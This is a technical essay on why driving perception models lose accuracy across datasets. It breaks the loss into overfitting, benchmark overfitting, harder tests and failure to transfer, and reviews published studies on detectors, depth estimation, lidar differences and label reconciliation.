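X − T = (H − T) + (F − H) + (O − F) + (X − O)

H − T is ordinary overfitting, the gap in error between examples the model has seen and examples it hasn't. F − H is benchmark overfitting, which appears when a research community compares designs on one test set for years and keeps those that happen to do well on it. O − F is due to a harder test, since even a model trained on B makes these extra errors. X − O is failure to transfer, the errors that training on B would have avoided.

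Suppose T is 2 percent, H is 5, F is 7, O is 11 and X is 18. Of the total rise of 16 points, 3 come from ordinary overfitting, 2 from benchmark overfitting, 4 from a harder test and 7 from failure to transfer. A paper that reported only H and X would show error rising from 5 to 18 percent. A reader might blame all 13 points on overfitting, although benchmark overfitting accounts for only 2 and the rest come from the harder test and failure to transfer.

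The equation is an identity, so it holds for any five numbers. Any step can be negative, for example when B is easier than A. Small steps are hard to measure. With 1,000 independent examples in each test, the 95 percent margin of error on F − H in this example is about 2.1 points, as large as the effect. With 10,000 in each, it is about 0.7 points.

### When the reference misleads

The split between a harder test and failure to transfer depends entirely on O, which can be wrong in either direction.

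If B has few training examples, the reference is a poor model and O is too high. Suppose that with ample data the reference would have reached 8 percent instead of 11. The harder test then accounts for 1 point instead of 4, and failure to transfer for 10 instead of 7. A badly tuned reference has the same effect.

Different labelling rules have the opposite effect. A's annotators might draw boxes around only the visible part of a pedestrian, while B's draw them around the whole body, including legs hidden behind a parked car. A detector trained on A then finds the pedestrian but draws a box that counts as a miss on B. The reference has learned B's rule and doesn't make this mistake, so the misses count towards X − O, although they may make no difference to how the car drives. A team that moves a car detector from KITTI to Waymo Open would have to rule this out before attributing the drop to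 the model.

O is also too low if the research community has tuned the design to B's test set, or if B's training and test drives cover the same streets. Either one makes transfer look worse than it is.

### Re-collected test sets

Published driving studies rarely include F, because few teams collect a dataset a second time. The best-known attempts come from image classification. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used heavily for almost a decade, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, they drew 2,000 new images from the same larger archive. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 Flickr photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals and hired crowd workers to check the labels,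 as the original team had done.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance can't explain drops this large, since the 95 percent margin of error with 10,000 images is at most 1 point. The remaining explanations are reuse of the old test set and some difference between the old and new images.

A single model's drop can't separate these two causes, so Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning against the same test images. If tuning had inflated the scores, the later models should have lost the most on new images, and some should have fallen behind older ones. Instead, the ranking hardly changed and the better models lost less. On CIFAR-10 the best model dropped from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, while a method that predates modern networks dropped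 from 85.6 to 73.1. On ImageNet, the straight line that best fits the results is

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so a model 10 points ahead on the old images was about 11 points ahead on the new ones. This pattern points to a shift in the data rather than to reuse. It doesn't rule out reuse completely, because tuning could have raised every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave both the ranking and the slope as they are.

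The researchers then found a difference between the images that could explain the drop. For each photograph, they recorded the selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agreed that it showed the stated class. They assembled three test sets from the same pool, all correctly labelled. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set for the set with an average selection frequency of 0.73, 3.2 points lower at 0.85, and 2.1 points higher at 0.93. The main results use the 0.73 set because it seemed to match the original, which had a frequency of 0.71.

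That match was worse than it looked. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that about ten workers had rated each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. They compare the problem to matching fair coins to rigged ones that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few of the fair coins will land heads every time and appear to match the rigged ones. Similarly, chance was more likely to have raised the measured frequency of a high-scoring Flickr photograph than that of an ImageNet photograph with the same figure, because the ImageNet team had already filtered out most of the confusing pictures.

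Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers rate each image again. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for the new ones, so the new test was harder. After correcting for the bias, they could not account for 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop. Benchmark overfitting on ImageNet could contribute to those 3.6 points, as could any other difference between the two sets. Even a careful attempt to measure F can produce a different distribution by accident. A second campaign to record driving data in the same city, with new annotators, would face the same risk.

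### Reuse without a shift

Competitions on Kaggle, a platform where thousands of people submit models for the same task, avoid this problem. Kaggle usually splits a test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public score after every submission and their private score only at the end. The public score therefore corresponds to H and the private score to F, and there is no distribution shift between the two parts because the split is random.

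Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared public and private test scores in 120 competitions. In the 34 that used plain accuracy, most average differences were between −2 and +2 points and centred on zero, as chance alone would produce. Five competitions had larger gaps. One of them had not split its test data randomly. The other four had test sets that were tiny or, in one case, effectively tiny, with about 4,000 examples recorded from only seven people. Among the top tenth of submissions, which contestants had tuned the most, the researchers found some signs of overfitting, but typically of less than 1 point. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

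Test-set size matters because of the inequality for held-out tests. If k models, all fixed in advance, are scored on the same test set of n examples, then with probability 1 − δ every score lies within √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)) of its true value. For 10,000 models and δ = 0.05, this margin is 2.5 points with 10,000 examples and 25 points with 100. Errors can exceed the margin if a developer adjusts each new model in response to the previous score, because the models are then no longer fixed in advance.

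According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Nobody had released the tasks, but each score reveals a little about them. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, is also less reassuring than Roelofs and colleagues. It concludes that contestants can easily overfit the public leaderboard. Some of its examples are the competitions with the largest gaps between public and private scores, so they show that overfitting happens but not how often.

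Driving datasets are more like the seven-person competition than a typical one. nuScenes and Waymo Open each have only 150 test scenes, and the frames within a scene are far from independent. The reassuring Kaggle results therefore don't necessarily apply to driving models, which may still be overfitting to their benchmarks.

### How far rankings can be trusted

Why would a shift leave the ranking of models alone? Recht and colleagues offer a simple model. Each image has a difficulty, which follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill s. If the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then the classifier's accuracy on the whole test set is

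accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A new test set changes μ and σ but not a classifier's skill s, so the more skilled classifier still scores higher. If we apply Φ⁻¹ to both accuracies, which puts them on the probit scale, all the classifiers' old and new results fall on a straight line.

For example, if two detectors have error rates of 10 and 5 percent, and the new test lowers both accuracies by 0.5 on the probit scale, their error rates rise to 21.7 and 12.6 percent. The weaker detector loses 11.7 points and the stronger one 7.6, although neither has overfitted. The CIFAR-10 results show this pattern.

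Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, checked how widely the straight line holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks, and tested them on data from inside and outside the training distribution. The line's R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.996 for the re-collected ImageNet images and 0.984 for satellite photographs taken in later years than the training data. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved the model along the line but not off it.

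The linear relationship was weaker or absent in other cases. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, R² was 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models that were not. With random noise added to CIFAR-10 images, it fell to 0.44. Models that were all 95 percent accurate on tissue slides from the hospitals in their training data ranged from about 50 percent, which is chance level, to 95 percent on slides from a new hospital. Changed rankings therefore don't prove test-set reuse either, since a shift can also produce them.

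Later work has narrowed the conditions further. The main problem is spurious correlation, in which a cue happens to accompany the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, a pedestrian detector might learn to expect zebra crossings. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that when such cues are present, the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data bends into a moon shape. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that when many training labels in image datasets were wrong and models fitted those errors completely, the models that scored better on familiar data scored worse on new data. Stopping the training early restored the usual relation. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that try to predict a model's accuracy on new data without labels, and found that they fail on data with strong spurious correlations. A developer who suspects such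 cues has to measure accuracy on new data directly.

An unchanged ranking also doesn't show whether the new test is harder or the models failed to transfer, since either can affect all models alike. Miller and colleagues separated the two on CIFAR-10 by testing models trained only on ImageNet, whose training didn't favour the old CIFAR-10 images over the new ones. These models lost less accuracy on the new images than models trained on CIFAR-10 did, but they still lost some. The drop for the CIFAR-10 models therefore came partly from what those models had learned from their training set and partly from a harder test.

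None of these experiments used driving data. They make reuse a less likely explanation for a large drop, but they don't show what happens when researchers design a detector around one street dataset.

### Pedestrian detectors that lost their lead

In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) examined this by training detectors on CityPersons and testing them on Caltech, a pedestrian dataset from about 10 hours of driving in Los Angeles. Some of the detectors were designed specifically for pedestrians, and others were general object detectors. The figures below are log-average miss rates in percent (lower is better), with the standard limits on pedestrian size and visibility. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

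| Detector | CityPersons only (H) | CityPersons to Caltech (X) | Caltech only (O) | X − O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRCNN, tailored | 15.4 | 21.1 | 8.7 | 12.4 |
| FRCNN, plain | 24.1 | 17.6 | 12.2 | 5.4 |
| ALFNet, tailored | 12.0 | 17.8 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| CSP, tailored | 11.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| BGCNet, tailored | 8.8 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, general | 16.4 | 11.8 | 9.7 | 2.1 |
| Cascade R-CNN, general | 11.2 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 2.6 |

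When trained on another dataset, all four tailored detectors made more than twice as many errors on Caltech as the same designs trained on Caltech. Cascade R-CNN's error rose from 6.2 to 8.8, which Hasan and colleagues call comparable, although it is a 42 percent increase. Cascade R-CNN had done worse than CSP and BGCNet on CityPersons but did better than both on Caltech.

The measured drop depends heavily on the reference. CSP's error was 11.0 on the dataset it was trained on and 12.1 on Caltech, a rise of only 1.1 points. Training on Caltech would have given 5.0, so the failure to transfer added 7.1 points. Most of that doesn't show in the comparison between datasets because Caltech is 6 points easier.

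The most direct evidence about design comes from FRCNN, which the researchers ran with and without its pedestrian-specific settings. These include preset box sizes, a finer grid for scanning the image, and special handling of regions that the annotators had marked to be ignored. Both versions used the same backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from an image. The settings cut the error on CityPersons from 24.1 to 15.4, but raised it from 17.6 to 21.1 when the detector moved to Caltech. In the opposite direction, from Caltech to CityPersons, the tailored version stayed ahead, with 46.9 against 52.4. So the settings did harm in one direction only. (All the detectors did badly in that direction, with errors from 36.5 to 52.4, probably because Caltech contains only 1,273 different people.)

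The other comparisons differ in backbone as well as design. With the same backbone as Cascade R-CNN, CSP's error on Caltech after training on CityPersons fell from 12.1 to 10.1. Cascade R-CNN's error was still lower, at 8.8, even though its error on CityPersons was higher (11.2 against 9.4). Design therefore seems to explain part of the gap, but less than the table suggests.

Hasan and colleagues describe this as overfitting to a dataset. Whether it is benchmark overfitting depends on F, which they did not measure. Box sizes chosen to suit CityPersons would probably also suit new photographs from the same cities, taken with the same camera and labelled by the same rules. In that case F would be close to H, and the lost lead would be a failure to transfer. If the designers had instead tuned their settings to the 500 images of the CityPersons validation set, F would be clearly higher than H.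 The reversed ranking is consistent with both explanations. Rankings also change between datasets among models that predict whether a pedestrian will cross the road, so such changes are not limited to detectors.

The same paper contains two examples of a misleading reference. On EuroCity Persons, a larger dataset from 12 countries, CSP had an error of 19.6 after training on CityPersons and 19.4 after training on EuroCity Persons itself. X − O is only 0.2, which suggests almost perfect transfer, but the gap is small because CSP's reference was poor. Cascade R-CNN had a gap of 10.5, with errors of 17.4 and 6.9, yet it did better than CSP in both cases. On Caltech, a Cascade R-CNN trained on pictures of people from the web had an error of 3.4 without training on any Caltech images, well below its reference of 6.2. A small dataset like Caltech may not be enough to train a good reference.

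### Validation on the same streets

In driving data, the held-out error can also be too low, regardless of tuning, because the training and test sets may contain the same streets. Splitting a dataset by scene keeps neighbouring video frames together, but if a car drives down the same street on two different days, one drive may end up in the training set and the other in the test set.

This matters most for online mapping, in which a model draws the lanes, road edges and crossings around the car from its sensors instead of looking them up in a stored map. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured the geographic overlap between training and evaluation samples in the task's two main datasets. In nuScenes, 79.4 percent of validation samples and 85.5 percent of test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the figures are 45.0 and 41.9 percent. A model can therefore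 output the lanes that appeared with a particular shopfront or traffic sign in training, without using the road markings.

The researchers redrew the boundaries so that training and test samples came from different parts of the same cities, with similar mixes of neighbourhoods, weather and time of day. The overlap between the two sets fell to about 1 percent in nuScenes and zero in Argoverse 2. Some methods lost more than 45 points of mean average precision, which is averaged over the types of map element. The new split also changed which design choices seemed worthwhile. For example, training a model to estimate depth as a side task helped less than earlier work had suggested. A second set of splits separates the data by city, which allows a stricter test.

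Geographic overlap between the training and test sets does less harm in object detection because, unlike lane markings, cars and pedestrians move between visits to the same place. The datasets' makers chose the original splits for that task.

Street overlap complicates the decomposition because "A's source" is ambiguous. Suppose a mapping model errs on 10 percent of samples from streets it has seen and 40 percent from new ones, and that 80 percent of the test samples come from familiar streets. Then H is 16 percent. New drives down the same mix of streets would also give about 16 percent, so F − H would be about zero. With new drives on new streets in the same city, F would be 40 percent, and the 24-point difference would be counted as benchmark overfitting even though nobody had tuned anything. The lower figure might be the relevant one for a robotaxi confined to mapped streets, but it would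 be badly misleading for a car sold to the public.

### Planning without looking

As Guan and colleagues noted, open-loop planning tests on nuScenes have a different weakness. A model can score well by extrapolating the car's own motion, because most cars' motion changes little over a few seconds and the displacement errors stay small.

Averages hide the cases that matter. Suppose a planner that ignores its cameras is off by 0.3 metres in ordinary driving and by 3 metres when something ahead, such as a pedestrian, requires a reaction. A planner that uses its cameras is off by 0.4 and 1.5 metres. If 5 percent of the test cases require a reaction, the planner that ignores its cameras scores better, with an average error of 0.44 metres against 0.46.

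None of the four steps in the decomposition would expose this shortcut. It works on held-out drives and on fresh drives from the same city. It would also work fairly well on a second dataset, since cars in other cities also continue their recent motion, so X could be low as well. The fault is in the measure, so a cross-dataset test that uses the same measure has the same fault. Testers can find it by giving a simple model only the car's speed and recent path and comparing its score with the full planner's. They can also blank out the cameras and see whether the planned path changes, or run the planner in closed loop.

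### A protocol for telling the causes apart

The following steps would let a team identify the causes of most of a cross-dataset drop. They are drawn from the methods and failures above and are not an established standard.

1. Make the labels and scores comparable. Use only classes that both datasets contain, with the same matching rule and the same minimum object size. Relabel a few hundred images from B by A's rules, to estimate how much of X comes from labelling.
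2. Split both datasets by place, and publish the share of test samples within 5 metres of a training sample.
3. Before any tuning starts, set aside a random part of A as the fresh sample, and score models on it only once, at the end. A sample collected years later is second best, because it may differ in ways that are hard to detect, as the ImageNet replication did.
4. Train the reference on half of B and then on all of it. If its error is still falling steeply, B is too small and O is too high. Train another reference on A and B together, and use whichever does better on B.
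5. Test several designs, old and new, tailored and plain, with several random seeds for each.
6. Add baselines that lack the information the task is supposed to require, such as a planner without cameras, or a mapping model that returns the map of the nearest training sample.
7. Calculate margins of error by resampling whole drives, not single frames.

Benchmark overfitting would appear in these results as a larger gap between H and F for the more heavily tuned designs. If F stays close to H but O is high for every design, B is the harder test. If O is low and X is high, the model has failed to transfer, and comparing tailored with plain designs helps show whether the design or the training data is responsible. A low X is encouraging only if the baselines in step 6 do clearly worse.

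It is too late to do step 3 for most public datasets, because researchers have used the test sets for years. People who use these datasets can report O − H, but they can't tell how much of it comes from benchmark overfitting and how much from a harder test. A robotaxi operator is in a better position because its fleet can record a fresh sample from the same streets every week.

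## How perception carries over between datasets

A perception model trained on one dataset usually does worse on a second dataset than a model trained on that second dataset. Hasan and colleagues found this for pedestrian detectors, and others have found it for cars, distances and road surfaces. Datasets differ in many ways at once, but researchers have isolated some of the differences. Differences in car size have been fairly easy to correct, but differences between lidar sensors have been harder.

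### Object size

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained two lidar detectors, PointRCNN and PIXOR, on each of five datasets and tested them on the others. The datasets were KITTI, Argoverse, nuScenes, Waymo Open and Lyft Level 5, which was recorded around Palo Alto, California. They reported that a detector trained on KITTI did 36 percent worse on Waymo than one trained on Waymo. The gap was wider for PointRCNN on unobstructed cars within 30 metres, where its average precision on Waymo was 85.3 after training on Waymo and 11.9 after training on KITTI. When the researchers compared the boxes only as seen from above, the scores were 90.1 and 45.2.

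Detectors trained elsewhere found the cars in KITTI but drew inaccurate boxes around them. A box counted as correct only if its intersection over union with the true box was above 0.7. When that threshold was lowered to about 0.4, these detectors did about as well on KITTI as the one trained there.

Differences in car size were a likely reason. A lidar measures only the near sides of a car, so a detector has to estimate the rest from the cars in its training data. The best-selling vehicle in Germany was the Volkswagen Golf, about 4 metres long, and in the United States it was the Ford F-Series truck, over 5 metres long.

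Suppose a car's true box is 4.8 metres long, 1.9 wide and 1.7 high, and a detector draws a box of 4.0 by 1.7 by 1.5 metres entirely inside it. The overlap is 10.2 cubic metres out of 15.5, or 0.66, which counts as a miss. Viewed from above, the overlap is 6.8 square metres out of 9.1, or 0.75, which counts as a hit. Such errors would explain why the three-dimensional scores fell so much further than the overhead ones.

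To isolate the effect of size, Wang and colleagues kept each detected box's position and direction but replaced its dimensions with those of the actual car. The table gives PointRCNN's three-dimensional average precision after training on KITTI, for unobstructed cars within 30 metres. For reference, the last column gives its precision after training on the target dataset instead.

| Tested on | No correction | True sizes | Mean-size correction | 10 labelled scenes | Trained on target |
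|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 27.7 | 65.7 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
| nuScenes | 13.3 | 33.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 38.1 |
| Waymo | 11.9 | 77.1 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 85.3 |

On Waymo, giving the KITTI detector the true sizes closed 65.2 points of a 73.4-point gap. This somewhat overstates the role of size, because the reference detector had to estimate sizes and would also have improved with the true ones. On Argoverse, the KITTI detector with true sizes outperformed the reference.

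A driving system has no access to the true size of each car it encounters, but its developer can find out the average size in a new country. Wang and colleagues calculated the difference in mean height, width and length between cars in KITTI and Waymo. They enlarged every labelled car in the KITTI training scenes by that amount, stretched the lidar points inside it to match, and trained the detector further on the altered scenes. This raised the score on Waymo by 41.4 points, to 53.3. The remaining gap to 77.1 is probably due in part to the variety of cars, since enlarging every car by the same amount doesn't train a detector to tell a compact car from a pickup.

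A cruder version, which added the size difference to the detector's output, reached only 16.2 on Waymo and cut the Argoverse score from 27.7 to 9.0. The detector had already made its boxes slightly larger for the bigger cars, so adding the full difference made them too large.

These detectors date from before 2020. Newer ones may estimate size better, although their sensors still capture only the near sides of a car. At an overlap threshold of 0.7, cross-dataset average precision counts a car whose box is 80 centimetres too short as a miss, the same as a car the detector never found. The short box could cause trouble when the vehicle merges in front of that car, but an undetected car is a much more serious hazard.

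### Camera geometry and image processing

An image from a single camera doesn't record distance. If an object of height H spans h pixels, its distance is approximately

Z = f × H / h

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A network trained on images from one camera can learn to convert pixel heights into distances without ever representing f, because f never changes.

Suppose the focal length f is 700 pixels in the training data. A car 1.5 metres tall and 30 metres away then spans 35 pixels. Through a camera with f = 1,000, the same car spans 50 pixels, and the network estimates its distance as 21 metres. A developer who knows both focal lengths can easily correct this by multiplying the output by 1,000/700 or by resizing the image before it enters the network. Either correction requires the new camera's calibration but no images from the new location.

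Researchers often score depth networks by δ1, the share of pixels for which the predicted distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true one:

δ1 = share of pixels with max(predicted/true, true/predicted) < 1.25

The network in the example is off by a factor of 1.43 everywhere, so its δ1 is zero even though it orders every object correctly.

*ROVR-Open-Dataset* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of about 200,000 driving frames from North America, Europe and Asia, with distances measured by lidar. Depth networks trained on KITTI have a δ1 accuracy of about 0.98 on KITTI, but three designs trained there scored between 0.07 and 0.15 on ROVR. The same designs scored between 0.84 and 0.89 when trained on ROVR, so a harder test explains only a small part of the fall. Guo and colleagues summarise the fall as a drop from above 0.98 to below 0.25, but this doesn't hold for every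 training set, since a network trained on nuScenes scored 0.42 on ROVR.

The researchers attribute the collapse to what the networks had learned about KITTI's roads, vehicle motion and camera, but they did not vary these separately, and their other measurements suggest a mixture of causes. One KITTI-trained network placed only 15 percent of ROVR's pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance but 75 percent within a factor of 1.95, which is what a wrong overall scale would produce. But on a measure that ignores overall scale, its error was still 48.8, against 29.3 for its ROVR-trained counterpart. Part of the drop may also come from the test procedure, because the researchers resized ROVR's images to the training resolution, which changes the apparent size of objects. ROVR Labs, which employs one of the researchers, funded the work.

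Two real cameras usually differ in many properties besides focal length. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Generalization*, avoided this problem by simulating the camera. They generated city scenes by computer, calculated the light that would reach the sensor, and changed one camera property at a time before training and testing a car detector.

The choice of colour filter hardly mattered, with average precision between 0.79 and 0.80 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for every combination tested. The number of brightness levels mattered more. With monochrome images, a detector scored 0.79 when training and test images had the same number of levels, but 0.62 when it was trained on 256 levels and tested on 1,024. Detectors also transferred poorly between images with different gamma correction, a routine adjustment that brightens the dark parts of a picture. A detector trained on coarse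 pixels worked well on pixels half the size, but one trained on fine pixels did badly on coarser ones.

A carmaker can control most of these settings. It can keep the processing unchanged when it replaces a camera, or simulate the new camera and train on the simulated images before the hardware exists. Even in 2019, a detector that Liu and colleagues trained only on simulated images scored 0.62 on KITTI, close to the scores of detectors trained on real images from Cityscapes (0.65) and BDD100K (0.67).

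### Lidar pattern

Lidar models differ in the number and angles of their beams. Wang and colleagues counted about ten times as many points per car in Waymo Open as in nuScenes, whose lidar has 32 beams. A detector trained on the sparse nuScenes data did better on denser datasets than on nuScenes itself, with overhead scores of 73.4 on nuScenes, 78.8 on Waymo and 89.0 on Lyft. Sensor quality therefore seems to matter more on the road than in the training data.

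The choice of architecture also affects how much performance drops when the lidar changes. In *BEVal*, Diaz-Zapata, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared three models that draw an overhead map of the area around the vehicle. The map covers 100 by 100 metres in half-metre cells, and the model marks which cells contain vehicles, people or drivable road. They used the nuScenes and Woven Planet (formerly Lyft) datasets. The table gives intersection over union for vehicle cells, in percent.

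| Model | nuScenes, trained there | nuScenes, trained on Woven Planet | Woven Planet, trained there | Woven Planet, trained on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSS (cameras only) | 33.0 | 10.5 | 27.1 | 22.6 |
| LAPT (cameras, with lidar used for distance) | 47.0 | 22.3 | 58.0 | 37.2 |
| LAPT-PP (cameras and full lidar shape) | 53.1 | 10.5 | 71.4 | 14.1 |

Of these models, LAPT-PP relies most on lidar. It scored highest on each dataset when trained on that dataset, but lost about 80 percent of its score when tested on the other, whichever dataset it was trained on. A developer who compared these models on a single dataset would choose the one that depends most on having the same sensor.

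Diaz-Zapata and colleagues had already tried to correct for density by thinning Woven Planet's scans from a median of 65,568 points to 35,498, close to the 34,720 in nuScenes. LAPT-PP still failed, so the number of points can't be the whole explanation. Thinning doesn't reproduce the nuScenes sensor's beam angles or mounting height, and it doesn't change the size of the cars. The researchers report no scores without thinning, so one can't tell how much it helped. Thinning also can't make a sparse scan match a dense one, because the sparse lidar never measured the missing points.

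The drop was worst for people. LAPT-PP scored 34.0 for people in nuScenes after training on nuScenes, and 0.5 after training on Woven Planet. A person covers only one or two cells of this map, so small position errors may explain part of the drop, but a planner could do very little with such a map.

### Scenes and locations

Detectors also learn from an object's context, such as where cars usually appear in the image and what is behind them. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained the same detector with the same recipe on two street datasets and two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and Objects365. The scores below are average precision from 0 to 1, averaged over object classes and over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

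| Trained on | Tested on Cityscapes | Tested on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.402 | 0.025 |
| BDD100K | 0.275 | 0.298 |
| COCO | 0.206 | 0.131 |
| Objects365 | 0.268 | 0.103 |

A detector trained on BDD100K worked fairly well on Cityscapes, but one trained on Cityscapes failed almost completely on BDD100K. (These directions follow the paper's abstract and the headings of its results table; its discussion reverses some of them.) On BDD100K, a detector trained on everyday photographs did several times better than one trained on Cityscapes, even though Cityscapes consists entirely of street scenes. These are all daytime scenes from one part of Europe, whereas BDD100K includes night, rain and snow and was filmed with many different cameras. Variety in the training data seems to have mattered more than whether the pictures showed traffic.

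This comparison can't separate the effect of the scenes from that of the cameras. Liu and colleagues came closer by training separate detectors on city and highway images from BDD100K. On highways, the city-trained detector scored 0.66 and the highway-trained one 0.68. On city streets, the city-trained detector scored 0.69 and the highway-trained one 0.67. Changing the type of road therefore lowered the score by only about 0.02 when the image sources were similar.

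They also found a much smaller drop from Cityscapes to BDD100K, to 0.42 against a reference of 0.69. They used only daytime city streets and scored only cars, with an overlap threshold of 0.5. Darkness and bad weather, or the stricter scoring and additional classes, may therefore explain some of the near-total failure in the 2026 results.

### Annotation rules

Labelling rules may partly explain why detectors trained on KITTI transferred poorly in experiments by Liu and colleagues. A detector trained on KITTI scored 0.90 on KITTI, 0.25 on BDD100K and 0.35 on Cityscapes. Detectors transferred much better between BDD100K and Cityscapes. KITTI's annotators labelled a car only if its box was at least 25 pixels high, while the other datasets include smaller ones. A detector trained on KITTI therefore sees no labelled examples of small cars and may learn to treat them as background. Every small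 car it ignores on BDD100K counts as a miss.

The rule was only part of the problem. Liu and colleagues also tested their detectors on simulated images in which they knew the distance to every car. Detectors trained on other datasets did worse at all distances, including close up, where cars appear large.

Class names can also differ between datasets. Chakraborty and colleagues measured the effect by replacing each predicted class with the closest class in the target dataset, using CLIP, a model that can measure how similar two labels are in meaning. If no class was close enough, they left the prediction unchanged. Scores rose by only 0.01 to 0.04. For models trained on Cityscapes and tested on BDD100K, the score rose from 0.025 to 0.040, so mismatched names explain very little of that failure.

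Their method left the boxes unchanged, so it couldn't detect differences in how tightly annotators had drawn them or whether they had included hidden parts of objects. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of object detection across datasets, lists such differences among five causes of failure and describes them as often overlooked.

Labels for overhead maps can also differ between datasets. Diaz-Zapata and colleagues took the drivable-road labels for nuScenes from its digital map, but for Woven Planet they had to extract them by colour from an image of the map. LAPT-PP's score for drivable road in nuScenes fell from 79.2 to 40.4 when they trained it on Woven Planet instead. Some of that drop may be due to the two sets of labels defining the edge of the road differently.

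### Large pretrained models

Training on enough varied data might avoid all these problems by leaving few streets or cameras unfamiliar. Guo and colleagues tested several depth models pretrained on very large image collections, with no further training on ROVR. In normal light, UniDepth v2 had a δ1 of 0.65, UniK3D 0.44 and Depth Pro 0.11. A version of Depth Anything V2 fine-tuned on KITTI scored 0.05.

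UniDepth v2 did far better than the networks trained only on KITTI, and better than the one trained on nuScenes, but fell well short of the 0.85 to 0.89 that networks trained on ROVR reached in the same conditions. The differences between the pretrained models also show that a large training collection doesn't guarantee correct distances. Guo and colleagues found that the predictions often looked plausible but had the wrong scale. Some recent models account for the camera's focal length, though they usually assume an ideal lens and exact calibration.

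A single score can make these models look safer than they are. UniDepth v2's average relative error was 176 percent, compared with 18 percent for the best ROVR-trained network. About 9 percent of UniDepth v2's pixels were off by more than a factor of 1.95, and some must have been off by far more to produce such a high average.

Results like these test performance in an unseen place only if the pretraining data contained nothing from that place. Outsiders often can't check this when the pretraining images were collected from across the web.

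### Training on several datasets

A developer with less data can combine existing driving datasets, but first has to reconcile their labels. Bevandić, Oršić and colleagues (2021) worked on semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. Their paper, *Multi-domain semantic segmentation with overlapping labels*, gives the example of a pickup, which counts as a truck in one dataset, a car in another and a van in a third.

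Their solution was to split the conflicting classes into smaller ones that don't overlap, such as truck, pickup, van and car. Each original label then stands for a set of the new classes. If the label c covers the set m(c), and the model gives class u the probability p_u, the training penalty is

−ln Σ p_u, summed over all u in m(c)

Suppose the model gives a pixel a probability of 0.5 for truck and 0.3 for pickup, and the original label "truck" covers both. The penalty is −ln(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.22. If the label meant only trucks in the narrow sense, the penalty would be −ln 0.5 = 0.69, and training would push the model away from "pickup", which may be correct.

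A model can learn a class that has no separate label in its training data. Bevandić and colleagues relabelled half of the Cityscapes training images so that cars, buses and trucks were all "four-wheel vehicles", and the other half so that cars, bicycles and motorcycles were all "personal vehicles". The model still learned to recognise cars with an intersection over union of 93.6 percent, compared with 94.4 percent for a model trained on the original labels.

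Further tests used datasets left out of training. A model trained on two other street datasets, Vistas and WildDash 2, scored 69.0 percent on Cityscapes when the two label sets were kept separate and 71.4 percent when they were reconciled. A model whose training data included Cityscapes scored 77.0 percent. Reconciling the labels helped a little, but training on Cityscapes still gave a clear advantage. Some label conflicts would have taken too much work to resolve. For example, one dataset labels a car's windows as part of the car, while another labels whatever is visible through them.

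Diaz-Zapata and colleagues also trained on the two datasets together, which nearly restored LAPT-PP's vehicle scores, to 52.5 on nuScenes and 70.6 on Woven Planet. This mainly shows that one model can handle both sensors if it is trained on data from both. The experiment did not test whether the model would work in a third city with a different lidar.

### Using data from the new place

Other remedies use information about where the model will be tested. The size correction needs only three averages. Wang and colleagues took them from the target dataset's labels, but suggest that vehicle registration offices or car sales data could supply them. Further training on ten labelled Waymo scenes raised the KITTI detector's score there from 11.9 to 70.9, compared with 53.3 for the size correction. On nuScenes, further training on ten scenes helped slightly less than the size correction. Detectors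 trained on Lyft and Waymo needed only 20 labelled KITTI scenes to match one trained from scratch on 500.

Because labelling takes time, much research on adaptation combines labelled images from the original place with unlabelled ones from the target. In feature alignment, a second network learns to predict which place an image came from using the detector's internal features, while the detector learns features that make this difficult. The bound by Ben-David and colleagues suggests this approach, but Deshmukh and colleagues point out that the bound doesn't apply directly to object detection, where the later stages work on regions that the detector itself has selected. Alignment can also make objects harder to distinguish from background, or make detection worse if the two places have different proportions of cyclists and cars.

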